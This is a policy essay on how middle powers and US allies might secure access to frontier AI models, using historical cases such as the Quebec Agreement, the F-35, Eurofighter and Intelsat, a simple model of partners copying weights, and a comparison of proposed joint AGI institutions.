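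Britain gained only partial access. Britain and the United States could exchange information about large plants only through special arrangements approved by a joint committee, according to the rule quoted in a US government paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. British scientists helped design the bomb at Los Alamos but had almost no part in the plutonium plants at Hanford.

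The consent rule was applied once, on 4 July 1945, when the British representative on the committee agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. Britain did not want to refuse, so this did not test whether a refusal would have stopped the Americans.

Roosevelt and Churchill had also agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that full collaboration should continue after the war until both governments ended it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of this promise, so Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photocopy. In late 1945 negotiators drafted a replacement for the Quebec Agreement, but the two governments never completed it. Minutes published by the Office of the Historian record that Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, wanted it understood that the new document would completely supersede the old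 one.

In the summer of 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which ended the sharing of atomic secrets with every other country. Few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised Britain. Senior members learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947 and were appalled that it gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and let the United States take all the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo for two years, in return for limited technical information.

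By then Britain was building its own bomb. Ministers had approved the project in January 1947, and William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain tested the bomb in October 1952, but the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device the next month. In 1955 Britain still had only ten atomic bombs. It tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. In July 1958 the two countries signed a treaty to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information. Congress had just changed the law to let the US government share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves.

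The host's legislature, which had never approved the original promise, broke this arrangement. If a President privately assured allies of access to future AI models, the next Congress could overturn the assurance just as easily. The case also supports the worry that engineers who help run a shared model will take knowledge home, since Penney's team rebuilt much of the American design from memory and its own research.

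The British case is weaker evidence that the American cut-off caused Britain to build the bomb. Ministers wanted the bomb for influence and prestige, and they might have built it even if the Americans had kept sharing. British success was also not the only reason cooperation resumed in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, which gave the United States more reason to pool research with its allies.

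### Turkey and the Russian missiles

Turkey joined the F-35's development in 2002 and planned to buy 100 of the aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the plane's parts. In 2017 Turkey agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, for about $2.5 billion. It had considered the American Patriot system, but complained about the price and about how little technology the United States would share.

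American officials feared that the S-400's radar would let Russia learn how to detect the F-35, because Turkey would fly the jets near the radar every day and might need Russian help to maintain the S-400. Turkey proposed a joint technical group to study the risk, and the United States declined. The first S-400 parts reached Turkey on 12 July 2019. Five days later the White House announced that Turkey could not stay in the F-35 programme, because the jet "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform".

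The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million finding new suppliers, and estimated that Turkish companies would lose about $9 billion in future work. Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion towards the programme but could not take any aircraft home. Lockheed kept using Turkish parts for several years, longer than the announcement had suggested.

The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme because of the risk created by Turkey's purchase of the Russian S-400, although Turkey had neither misused the F-35 nor copied its secrets. Turkey wanted to stay and said the purchase broke none of its obligations to the other partners. An AI agreement should therefore specify in advance which foreign systems a member may run beside the shared model. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU bodies were testing Chinese models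 alongside American and European ones. Testing a model is a much smaller step than installing a Russian radar, but if a European agency later ran a Chinese model on the same network as an American one, the US government might object on similar grounds.

Turkey's relations with the United States had worsened after the attempted coup of 2016 and because the United States was arming Kurdish fighters in Syria, so the dispute does not show that American control over the F-35 drove Turkey away. Turkey also found it hard to become independent afterwards. Its own fighter, the Kaan, first flew in February 2024 with General Electric engines that needed US export licences.

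### Arms without German parts

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain build the Eurofighter together, and about a third of it comes from Germany. Each country can stop an export by refusing to let its parts go to the buyer. France and Germany tried to limit this kind of veto in the early 1970s. Their defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, agreed that neither country would normally block the other's sales of jointly made weapons.

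After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia and stopped sending parts for weapons that its partners were selling there. This held up a British plan to sell the Saudis 48 more Eurofighters. Jeremy Hunt, the British foreign secretary, wrote to his German counterpart in February 2019 to complain about the damage to British and European industry.

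Manufacturers began to talk about "German-free" products. Airbus considered redesigning its C295 transport aircraft to remove the German parts, which made up about 4 per cent of it and included the navigation lights. A country that contributes so little can block exports only until the manufacturer finds another supplier. Germany's third of the Eurofighter was much harder to replace, so Britain mostly had to wait for Germany to change its mind about selling the aircraft to Saudi Arabia. Germany dropped its objection in January 2024, by which time Saudi Arabia was reported to be asking about the Rafale, a French fighter made without German help.

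Germany's veto kept Saudi Arabia from getting extra Eurofighters for more than five years. The case is the clearest evidence that a veto over use can lead partners to build without the country that holds it. The veto damaged Germany's reputation as a partner, and the damage will show up mainly in projects that others choose not to share with it. Outsiders can rarely prove why a government made such a choice, and partners also leave for other reasons. France left the Eurofighter project in 1985, long before this dispute, because it wanted control of the design and an aircraft that could fly from its carriers.

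Governments have tried to keep the veto for important cases and give it up for minor ones. In October 2019 France and Germany agreed that a country whose parts made up less than 20 per cent of a weapon's value would generally not block its export. In March 2024 Japan relaxed its ban on exporting its new fighter with Britain and Italy, before the aircraft was ready to sell, though the cabinet must still approve each sale. Members of an AI agreement could likewise decide beforehand which uses a member may block and for how long. A member that supplies a few test questions should not be able to stop all the others from using the model.

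Germany also used its veto against Turkey, which tried to buy Eurofighters after losing access to the F-35. Germany held up the sale until July 2025, and Britain signed a contract to sell Turkey twenty of the jets that October.

### When it pays to leave

A simple calculation can show how fear of losing access might push a partner to copy the weights. The numbers are illustrative and do not measure any real alliance.

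Suppose membership is worth 10 a year to a partner, and going alone with a weaker model is worth 4 a year. The partner could also copy the weights and leave. The copy would be worth 30 in the first year, while it was still among the best models, but after that the partner would get 4 a year. The partner values each year 0.9 times as much as the year before.

A benefit of 10 a year for ever is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which adds up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. Going alone is worth 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40. Copying and leaving is worth

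30 + 0.9 × 40 = 66.

A partner that is sure of its membership therefore stays. Now suppose there is a chance *q* each year that the host will cut off access for good. The value of membership, *V*, becomes

V = 10 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × V + q × 40].

The partner gets 10 this year. Next year it is either still a member, which is again worth *V*, or on its own, which is worth 40. Solving for *V* gives

V = (10 + 36q) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9q).

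If *q* is 30 per cent, membership is worth 20.8 ÷ 0.37, or about 56. Taking a copy and leaving is worth 66, so the partner does that. Waiting a year first would reduce that value to about 62, because the host might cut the partner off before it acted. Staying and leaving are worth the same when *V* is 66, which happens when *q* is about 14.5 per cent.

A partner that cannot copy the weights would stay even if it were sure to lose access next year, since it would get 10 this year instead of 4. In this model, then, the risk of losing access makes a partner leave only if it has something valuable to take with it. A host that places readable weights abroad should therefore be especially careful about threatening to cut off supply.

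Changing one or two of the assumptions moves the result a good deal:

| Change to the example | Value of trying to copy and leave | Yearly risk of a cut-off above which the partner tries it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 14.5% |
| Better new models make membership worth 12 a year | 66 | 23% |
| The copy is still worth 15 in its second year | 76 | 7.5% |
| Half of all attempts to copy fail, and the host expels the partner | 53 | 40% |
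| The same, with a penalty of 10 for a failed attempt | 48 | 72% |
| Better open-weight models make going alone worth 6 a year | 84 | 7.4% |
| The same, and the copy is worth only 20 in its first year | 74 | 21% |

A steady supply of new models makes membership more valuable and makes a stolen copy go out of date sooner. Because frozen copies age so quickly, a first-year value of 30 may be too high for most kinds of work. But if the host keeps the best new models for its own agencies, as partners may suspect, membership loses its main attraction.

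Detection works best when it is early enough to stop a partner from copying the weights out of the building. If the host finds out afterwards, it can punish the partner but cannot get the weights back. Partners also have to believe that penalties will be imposed. The other members lose little by expelling a small member, but they might forgive a country that supplies half of their chips.

Open-weight models make it easier for a partner to leave, but they also make stealing less valuable. The last two rows of the table show that the same improvement in these models can either halve the risk a partner will tolerate or raise it well above its original level.

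The calculation is different for secret misuse, because the partner hopes to remain a member. If misusing the model for a year is worth an extra 5 and the host expels any partner it catches, a secure member would lose 60 from next year, which is worth 54 today. A 9 per cent chance of being caught is then enough to deter it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the host will cut the partner off anyway, the partner would lose only about 10 by being expelled, and deterring it takes a 49 per cent chance of being caught. A host that may drop its partners anyway therefore has to be much better at detecting misuse.

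The model leaves out that a country that goes alone may be invited back, as Britain was. If it earns 4 a year for twelve years, the time from the McMahon Act to the 1958 treaty, and is then a secure member for good, leaving without a copy is worth about 57 instead of 40. That is roughly the value of membership with a 30 per cent risk of a cut-off. Governments also care about prestige and may misjudge the risks, so whether each change raises or lowers the result matters more than the percentages.

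### The host can defect too

The model treats a cut-off as a chance event, but the host decides whether to impose one. Suppose a partner's money, chips and data are worth 3 a year to the host, and cutting the partner off would bring a single gain of 20, perhaps because the host could keep a new capability to itself during a crisis. The host would lose 3 a year from next year, which is worth 3 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 27 today. This is more than the gain of 20, so the host keeps its promise.

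If next year counts only 0.8 as much as this year, the loss is worth 3 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 12, and the host breaks its promise. A government near the end of its term may well give the future this little weight. The host would be more reluctant to break its promise if it expected its other partners to leave in protest. After the June 2026 order, the allies withdrew nothing in return, though the United States had no agreement with them to break.

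A host can also cheat in less visible ways. It could give partners a slightly weaker version of the model, delay new models by a few months, or use the shared model to spy on the other members. A partner that suspects any of this has more reason to take a copy of the model. If the host sees the partner preparing to do so, it has more reason to cut off the partner's access, though each side may believe it is only protecting itself.

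### Whether allies can make themselves necessary

Allies could make a cut-off less likely by giving the host more to lose. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, applies this argument to industry in his essay "Alliance Engine". Europe has factories, engineers and decades of production data, but no frontier models. American developers want to sell their models to industry, and they struggle to build enough data centres at home. Leicht proposes that European manufacturers use American models throughout their operations. Governments would use subsidies and looser rules on industrial data to encourage joint ventures.

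In *Forging a Pax Silica*, an essay about an American-led pact on AI supply chains, Leicht argues that shared values and strategic logic have not protected alliances from volatile national politics, and that the pact must rely on "hard leverage and mutual dependency" instead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that the right policies differ by country and should tie specific parts of an ally's industry to American development. The interviewer thought this would be fairly easy for Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands, which already supply parts of the chip industry, and asked what other countries should do.

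Cristina Caffarra, an economist who has worked on major competition cases, rejected the proposal in October 2026, calling it more dependency, "moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". Caffarra's *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* argues that the question is who controls the combined system once a factory depends on a model, and that a well-drafted contract cannot settle it.

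A second essay, Caffarra's *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* from November, argues that profits go to the side with more bargaining power, which depends on what each side could do without the other. A factory that has rebuilt its production around one American model has no good alternative. The model would also need access to the company's designs, prices, contracts and correspondence, and Caffarra doubts that this information would stay in Europe. European firms once expected fair terms from app stores because the stores needed apps, but there were only two stores and two million apps, so each firm had little bargaining power.

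Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that deep integration raises the value of membership from 10 to 13 a year but reduces the value of going alone from 4 to 1, because the factory can no longer work without the model. If the risk of a cut-off stays at 30 per cent a year, the overall value of membership falls from about 56 to about 42, as Caffarra would predict. If integration brings the risk below about 18 per cent, membership is worth more than it was before, as Leicht would predict. So they disagree about whether being useful to American companies restrains the American government.

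Supplying 900 parts for the F-35 did not save Turkey's place in the programme, because the Pentagon could replace them for a modest sum. Britain's share of the world's uranium was harder to replace, and in 1948 it secured Britain some information, but not the right of consent. Both examples suggest that a contribution protects an ally only as long as the host needs it and cannot get it elsewhere. John Anderson, the minister responsible for Britain's atomic research, recognised this in 1942, when he warned Churchill that Britain's early lead was a "dwindling asset" and that it should join forces with the Americans while it still had something to offer.

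Industrial data could lose its value in the same way. Once a developer has trained a model on a factory's records, the factory cannot remove what the model learned, just as a developer cannot recall weights it has shared. A supplier of chipmaking machines or memory chips is in a stronger position because its customers need new deliveries every year. A country whose main contribution is data should therefore insist that the data stay on machines it controls, perhaps in sealed facilities like those used for secret government work.

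Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure and rely less on American models, with help from open-weight models, which have narrowed the gap. Silicon Continent, a blog on European economic policy, warns that a European developer would earn nothing while spending billions to catch up. The gap may widen in the meantime if companies with better models can use them to improve faster. An ally that needs only a dependable fallback can avoid most of this cost.

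A fallback may be worth paying for even if the ally accepts most of Leicht's plan. Suppose the integrated factory spends 1 a year to keep a second model ready. Membership is then worth 12 a year instead of 13, but going alone is still worth 4. With a 30 per cent risk of a cut-off, integration with a fallback is worth about 62, compared with 42 without one and 56 for a factory that never integrated. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* similarly accepts partnerships with American companies, but advises middle powers to pool what requires scale and keep control of applications and deployment, particularly in health care, transport and other critical services.

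CEPA's *Europe Dominates AI’s Plumbing* argues that Europe should make itself essential in two or three layers of the AI industry, and picks energy infrastructure and cable connections. Supplying these gives Europe influence over what American companies build next. It is less clear that Europe could use them to reverse a cut-off, since switching off a data centre or a transatlantic cable would hurt European users as well. As with the F-35, allies have more bargaining power before they commit, which here means before anyone builds the data centres.

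Middle powers with weak bargaining positions might gain a strong one by acting together. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that they pool whatever American developers need from them and negotiate jointly for access. The blogger presents this as a cheap first step before a $500 billion attempt to build a frontier model, because a failed coalition would cost little and its structure could serve the later project. The coalition would be hard to keep together, because Washington could tempt a member to defect by offering it early access to the next model in exchange for a separate deal.

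In an essay, the research organisation Forethought advises middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies, and to be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses them the access their security requires. That threat might work for a country whose chips or bases the United States cannot do without, but Turkey's experience suggests that for a more replaceable country, even a partial turn towards a rival could cause the expulsion it was meant to prevent.

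## Proposals for a joint institution

Middle powers that bargain together for access still have to accept whatever model the developer builds. Several researchers have therefore proposed institutions through which allied governments would own the developer, fund it or vote on its decisions. Nobody has set one up, but the proposed rules show who would have control. Two schemes from the 1960s, one for satellites and one for nuclear missiles, show how allies reacted when the United States offered to share a technology it dominated.

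### Five designs

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States. Governments and companies would pay for a very large computing cluster in the United States and bring in leading developers to train a model on it. Belfield compares this to the F-35 programme, which has tiers of partners. The partnership would begin with a pilot. If the pilot went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best AI chips only to it.

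Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to chip production (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). They would contract the work to one or more companies and ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

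In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model, the developer would remain a private company, and people, firms and governments all over the world could buy shares in it. The country where it is headquartered would regulate it and promise not to nationalise it. Bostrom's main argument for the model is that investors and courts already know how to protect property rights, while a new treaty organisation could take years to set up and might not hold together under pressure.

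*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that excludes both superpowers. Bridge powers are countries that have researchers, data and chips, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The partnership would pool these resources in a few shared facilities and license the resulting models to its members.

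The lightest option needs no joint developer. A host promises partners access to its models in return for monitoring and safety commitments. Forethought proposes similar terms for countries outside the project. These countries must verifiably refrain from training any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, and must not attack members. In return, they get cheap but restricted access over a network, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The "trusted partners" scheme that G7 officials discussed in June 2026 could grow into something similar.

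| | US-led partnership | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment | Bridge-power developer | Monitored access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The US, allies and companies | Members, in proportion to their shares | Shareholders | Members, in money, chips, data or staff | The developer; partners pay for use |
| Who holds the weights | The US cluster, and perhaps licensed bodies in member states | Founding members hold encrypted parts | The company | Not specified | The developer |
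| Who may change the model | The US decides; licensed bodies may fine-tune copies | The contractor, within principles that members vote on | The company, within the host's rules | Not specified | The developer |
| Who votes | Nobody; the US consults the others | Member countries, by size of share | Shareholders, by class of share | Not specified | Nobody |
| Who can stop a use | The US | Founders, by vote or with a kill switch | The company and the host; other governments on their own territory | Not specified | The developer and the host |
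| What a departing member keeps | Not specified | Not specified | The proceeds from selling its shares | Not specified | Its own data and the answers it has received |

### Votes that follow money

Intelsat began with a dominant American share, which shrank over time. Eleven countries signed the first agreement in August 1964. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, managed the satellites and held 61 per cent of the votes, enough to block any decision. To pass important decisions, it needed the support of members with at least another 12.5 per cent. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to about a fifth by the end of the 1990s.

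Forethought proposes giving the United States 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

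Under these rules the United States could block any major decision. Any four other founders could do the same, including the four from the chip supply chain, although these four might own only 7 or 8 per cent of the shares. All nine founders together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds they need. If one of the smaller founders refused, the rest would usually need the support of some later members.

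The result changes if companies buy many of the shares, because they can own shares but cannot vote. Suppose companies buy the whole 23 per cent and the project counts only the shares that carry votes. The United States then holds 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, and meets the two-thirds requirement alone. Under the main proposal it would still need five other founders, but Forethought's draft treaty text leaves out that requirement. Under the draft text, if only voting shares count, the United States could therefore take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. A partner could fix this before signing with one sentence in the treaty.

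Forethought's proposal also follows Intelsat in starting with temporary arrangements, which permanent ones would replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That timing is bad for the smaller members. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the organisation still needed their traffic and ground stations. By the time this project's members negotiated, it might already have built AI that could do most of the work they had contributed. They would do better to agree at the start on a cap on the American vote that falls over time. Tying votes to use, as Intelsat did, would probably help them less, since American companies and agencies are likely to remain the heaviest users of AI for years.

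Belfield thinks allies are unlikely to get formal votes, because requiring consensus could produce gridlock and majority voting might let them outvote the United States. Belfield expects the US government to decide after consulting the allies, who could object or withdraw. The partnership would still have to keep most allies reasonably content to retain their money and chips.

Buying shares, as Bostrom suggests, would give a foreign government a more familiar kind of vote, but a company can separate ownership from control. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company had 99 one-vote shares and a single 1,000-vote share, foreign investors could own all 99 and still have only 9 per cent of the votes. Even a majority of the votes would not have helped them in June 2026, because the company would have had to obey the Commerce Department's order like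 any other American company.

### Who could stop a use

Forethought wants several governments to be able to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has built AGI. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each of the nine founders would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

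The plan leaves open whether one government could use a kill switch alone. If it could, and each of the nine governments had a 2 per cent chance each year of doing so by mistake or to win an argument, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent a year. Requiring four governments to act together would make a needless shutdown very unlikely, but the United States could then prevent a justified one by persuading a few allies not to act. It could also try to disconnect the switches in its own data centres, where the running machines would already hold readable weights.

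In the early 1960s, the United States proposed a more direct way to stop one ally from taking over a shared weapon. NATO's Multilateral Force would have been a fleet of 25 surface ships with 200 Polaris nuclear missiles. Sailors from at least three countries would have served on each ship, so no government could simply order a ship home. The members would have shared ownership and costs, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, and the main European contributors expected vetoes too.

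The mixed crews worked well enough in a trial on an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, but the plan met political opposition. France refused to join, Britain proposed a different force, and the Soviet Union objected to any West German share in nuclear weapons. Many Europeans saw little reason to pay for missiles they still could not fire without American consent. In December 1964, President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join. Two years later, NATO set up the Nuclear Planning Group, where allies discuss nuclear policy without owning the weapons.

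Belfield's partnership would invite the same complaint, because partners would help pay for a model whose use the United States controlled. But they would get more for their money than the Europeans would have, because they could use the model every day. Forethought's plan could also add mixed crews. If staff from several founding countries ran each data centre, a government that wanted to seize the model would have to remove the other countries' staff first, and those countries would notice.

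How well joint control protects against misuse depends partly on who the members are. Forethought argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a group of them is less likely to allow an AI-supported dictatorship than one leader chosen at random. Each member would also fear domination by the others and demand checks. Belfield adds that a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and what data it would use, which would make a secret run harder. But if the United States makes the decisions, the other members mostly learn what it tells them. The argument that joint control prevents misuse is stronger for Forethought's design, if the founders' votes and keys work as intended.

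### What a departing member keeps

Intelsat's permanent rules required the organization to pay a departing member for its share of the investment. A joint AI project could do the same, but the departing member would still need to replace the model. A hospital system that had spent two years building its software around that model would need time to switch to another.

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, but its other rules would penalize a former member that trained its own frontier model without permission. That country would lose its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade with the members. The treaty treats good standing as a major decision, so the country's former partners would judge it. These rules would discourage members from leaving to build a competitor. They would also make joining riskier, because a country that later distrusted the United States could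 not lawfully build an alternative.

Monitored access has a similar imbalance. A partner that agrees not to train frontier models gives up skills and data centres that take years to replace, while the host can cut off access in an afternoon. The simplest protection would be to make the promises conditional on each other, so that the partner's limits lapse if the host withholds access for more than, say, thirty days. The partner would still be years behind, but the host would know that cutting it off might create a new competitor.

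A withdrawal clause could give a departing member another year's use of the last version it had approved. The model would run in a sealed facility, and the member would not receive a readable copy. The host would risk little by agreeing, since that version would soon be outdated. The member's hospitals and agencies would have time to switch, and the member would have less reason to steal a copy before leaving. It should also get back any data that the project had not yet used in training.

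### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have so far produced only declarations and supply-chain agreements. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that Canada supported the idea but nothing binding came of it. Such an alliance would leave the companies in control of their models, which may be part of its appeal to them.

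The main American scheme is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing power. It has about two dozen members, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the common criticisms that the scheme is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best available forum. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* refers to economic value flowing through all levels of the AI supply chain, but focuses mainly on reliable supply.

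On 15 November 2026 ten of the governments signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. None is an EU member. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and proposed five working groups, on subjects such as security and the adoption of AI in the economy. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes the declaration's purpose as stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

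The declaration's list of sensitive technologies covers goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capacity, but does not name AI models or weights. Weights would fit under "software", and a hostile state that stole them could well gain the military advantage that the signatories want to prevent. So the declaration could oblige a partner to guard a model that it already holds. The signatories also spoke of mutually beneficial access to new technologies, but this does not give partners a right to use a particular model, inspect it or keep it running.

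Canada is outside Pax Silica but has joined other groups. On 9 November it signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which commits its signatories in general terms to advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers also joined, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

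Canada has also formed an AI alliance with Germany, which Canadian AI minister Evan Solomon showcased at the ALL IN conference in September. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) presents the alliance as a test of what two middle powers can do together. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, explains why the government chose national capacity, narrow laws and coalitions on particular issues over a single comprehensive AI law. Canada can therefore support an American-led alliance while building one with Germany.

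Japan and South Korea have national projects that other countries could join, though neither project gives foreign governments a vote. Forty-four Japanese companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories. Brookings reports that Noetra plans a general model around 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. South Korea is funding several groups of companies that are competing to build national models. Its science ministry counted eight notable Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones.

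### Chips, money and distance

A project without the United States or China would start with few chips. Abecassis and colleagues used Epoch AI's records of large computing clusters from October 2025 to compare countries' capacity, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The United States had 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six G7 countries 79,000 between them. Suppose each chip manages 400 trillion operations a second during training. A training run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's plan, would then take

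10²⁷ ÷ (79,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32 million seconds,

or about a year, if the six countries used every one of those chips for nothing else. The American chips could do it in 27 days.

Europe planned to narrow this gap with "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. Abecassis and colleagues expected five by 2027, each with at least 100,000 chips. Even if those chips were no faster than the H100, half a million could finish the same run in about 58 days. But the European Commission did not open its tender until July 2026, and Brookings expects the first sites to start operating around mid-2028. By 2030, according to Belfield, frontier runs could reach 10²⁹ operations. A run that size would take half a million H100s nearly sixteen years. Newer chips would shorten that considerably, but finishing in a practical time would probably still require many more of them.

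Training a single model costs less than staying at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues projected that one leading run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cluster for it would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They assumed that the cost of a run grows 2.4 times a year and the cost of a cluster 1.9 times, and they warned that such figures should be treated with caution. The projections leave out most of the research between runs. To keep up, a developer has to fund many failed experiments and then build a larger cluster.

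Leicht's estimate for a group of allied democracies is therefore much higher, at about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The European gigafactory programme, with up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion or more from investors, would cover about 7 per cent of Leicht's total. Rich countries could afford the rest, but no group of them has offered to fund it.

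The members would also have to decide where to train. When training is spread over several sites, each site usually gets a full copy of the model and a different part of the training data. Each site works out how its copy should change, and the sites then combine their changes. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, every site would have to send two terabytes per exchange, which takes 160 seconds on a line that carries 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the chips would be idle 94 per cent of the time.

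The sites can instead take a hundred steps before each exchange, which cuts the idle time to about 14 per cent. The copies then drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model may learn less from the same amount of training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was spread out in this way. These figures may not hold for a model a thousand times larger. French and British institutions are already working on a related method, in which national computing centres train a model together without sharing their data.

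Training in several countries also changes who controls the result. Every site needs the whole model in readable form, so a government that seizes its own site gets a working copy. If one of five equal sites left halfway through, the others would still have the model and would need 25 per cent longer for the rest of the run. For countries that trust each other, spreading the training is reasonable insurance against a single host, but it would defeat the purpose of Forethought's encrypted parts unless every site trained inside protected machines. Belfield prefers a single cluster because it is cheaper, easier to guard and easier to inspect for secret training runs.

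### Inside a US-led scheme or outside it

For most allies, the best argument for joining the United States is that they get the strongest models at a price they can afford. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with one superpower as one of four routes for middle powers, and calls it the most coherent choice for many of them. A country that takes this route commits to the superpower's products in return for guaranteed access and preferential treatment, and avoids the cost of developing its own models or a specialised industry. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. They would need access to the models to do this, but would not need to own them.

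The weak point is the guarantee. Britain had as close a relationship with American developers as any ally and still lost access to Fable 5 in June. The United States may also demand more loyalty than its partners expect. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a wider American statement on AI, but could not establish whether the department would send it. According to Brookings, the draft told the countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing up to Pax Silica. But the draft never mentioned China, so its wording could also cover a joint European and Japanese model.

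American pressure could also backfire. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, predicts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that calls for sovereignty will lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least in marginal cases.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models must either depend on a foreign supplier or be weaker for not using its products. A joint developer would guarantee its members access and strengthen their position in negotiations, even if its models were somewhat behind. The researchers also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes people who have spent their careers in American laboratories and may not want to leave. The spending would leave useful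 data centres, datasets and trained staff even if the project never reached the frontier.

Such a project would remain under some American control because it would run on American chips. Noetra alone plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. Brookings warns that Washington could attach conditions to chip licences or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Leicht supports a joint effort but cautions in *Import Imperatives* against concluding that a country which takes frontier AI seriously should build its own model. Leicht also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that good models will always be available somewhere, which leaves a country scrambling for access at the last minute.

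The value of independence depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026) sort the possibilities by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the motive and the means to restrict access to its best models. A guarantee of access would then be least reliable when allies most needed it. For that case, they advise allies to hold a position in the supply chain that the United States cannot easily replace, which would also help in nearly every other case.

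If open-weight models stay about four months behind the frontier, a $500 billion joint project that ended up six months behind would offer its members less capability than they could download for free. They would be paying for oversight of the model's training and sole control of its supply, which could matter a great deal to a defence ministry but very little to a tax office. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments may stop their companies from publishing weights as models become more dangerous. If so, the free alternative could disappear just when the bridge powers needed it, and they could not build a replacement in a few months.

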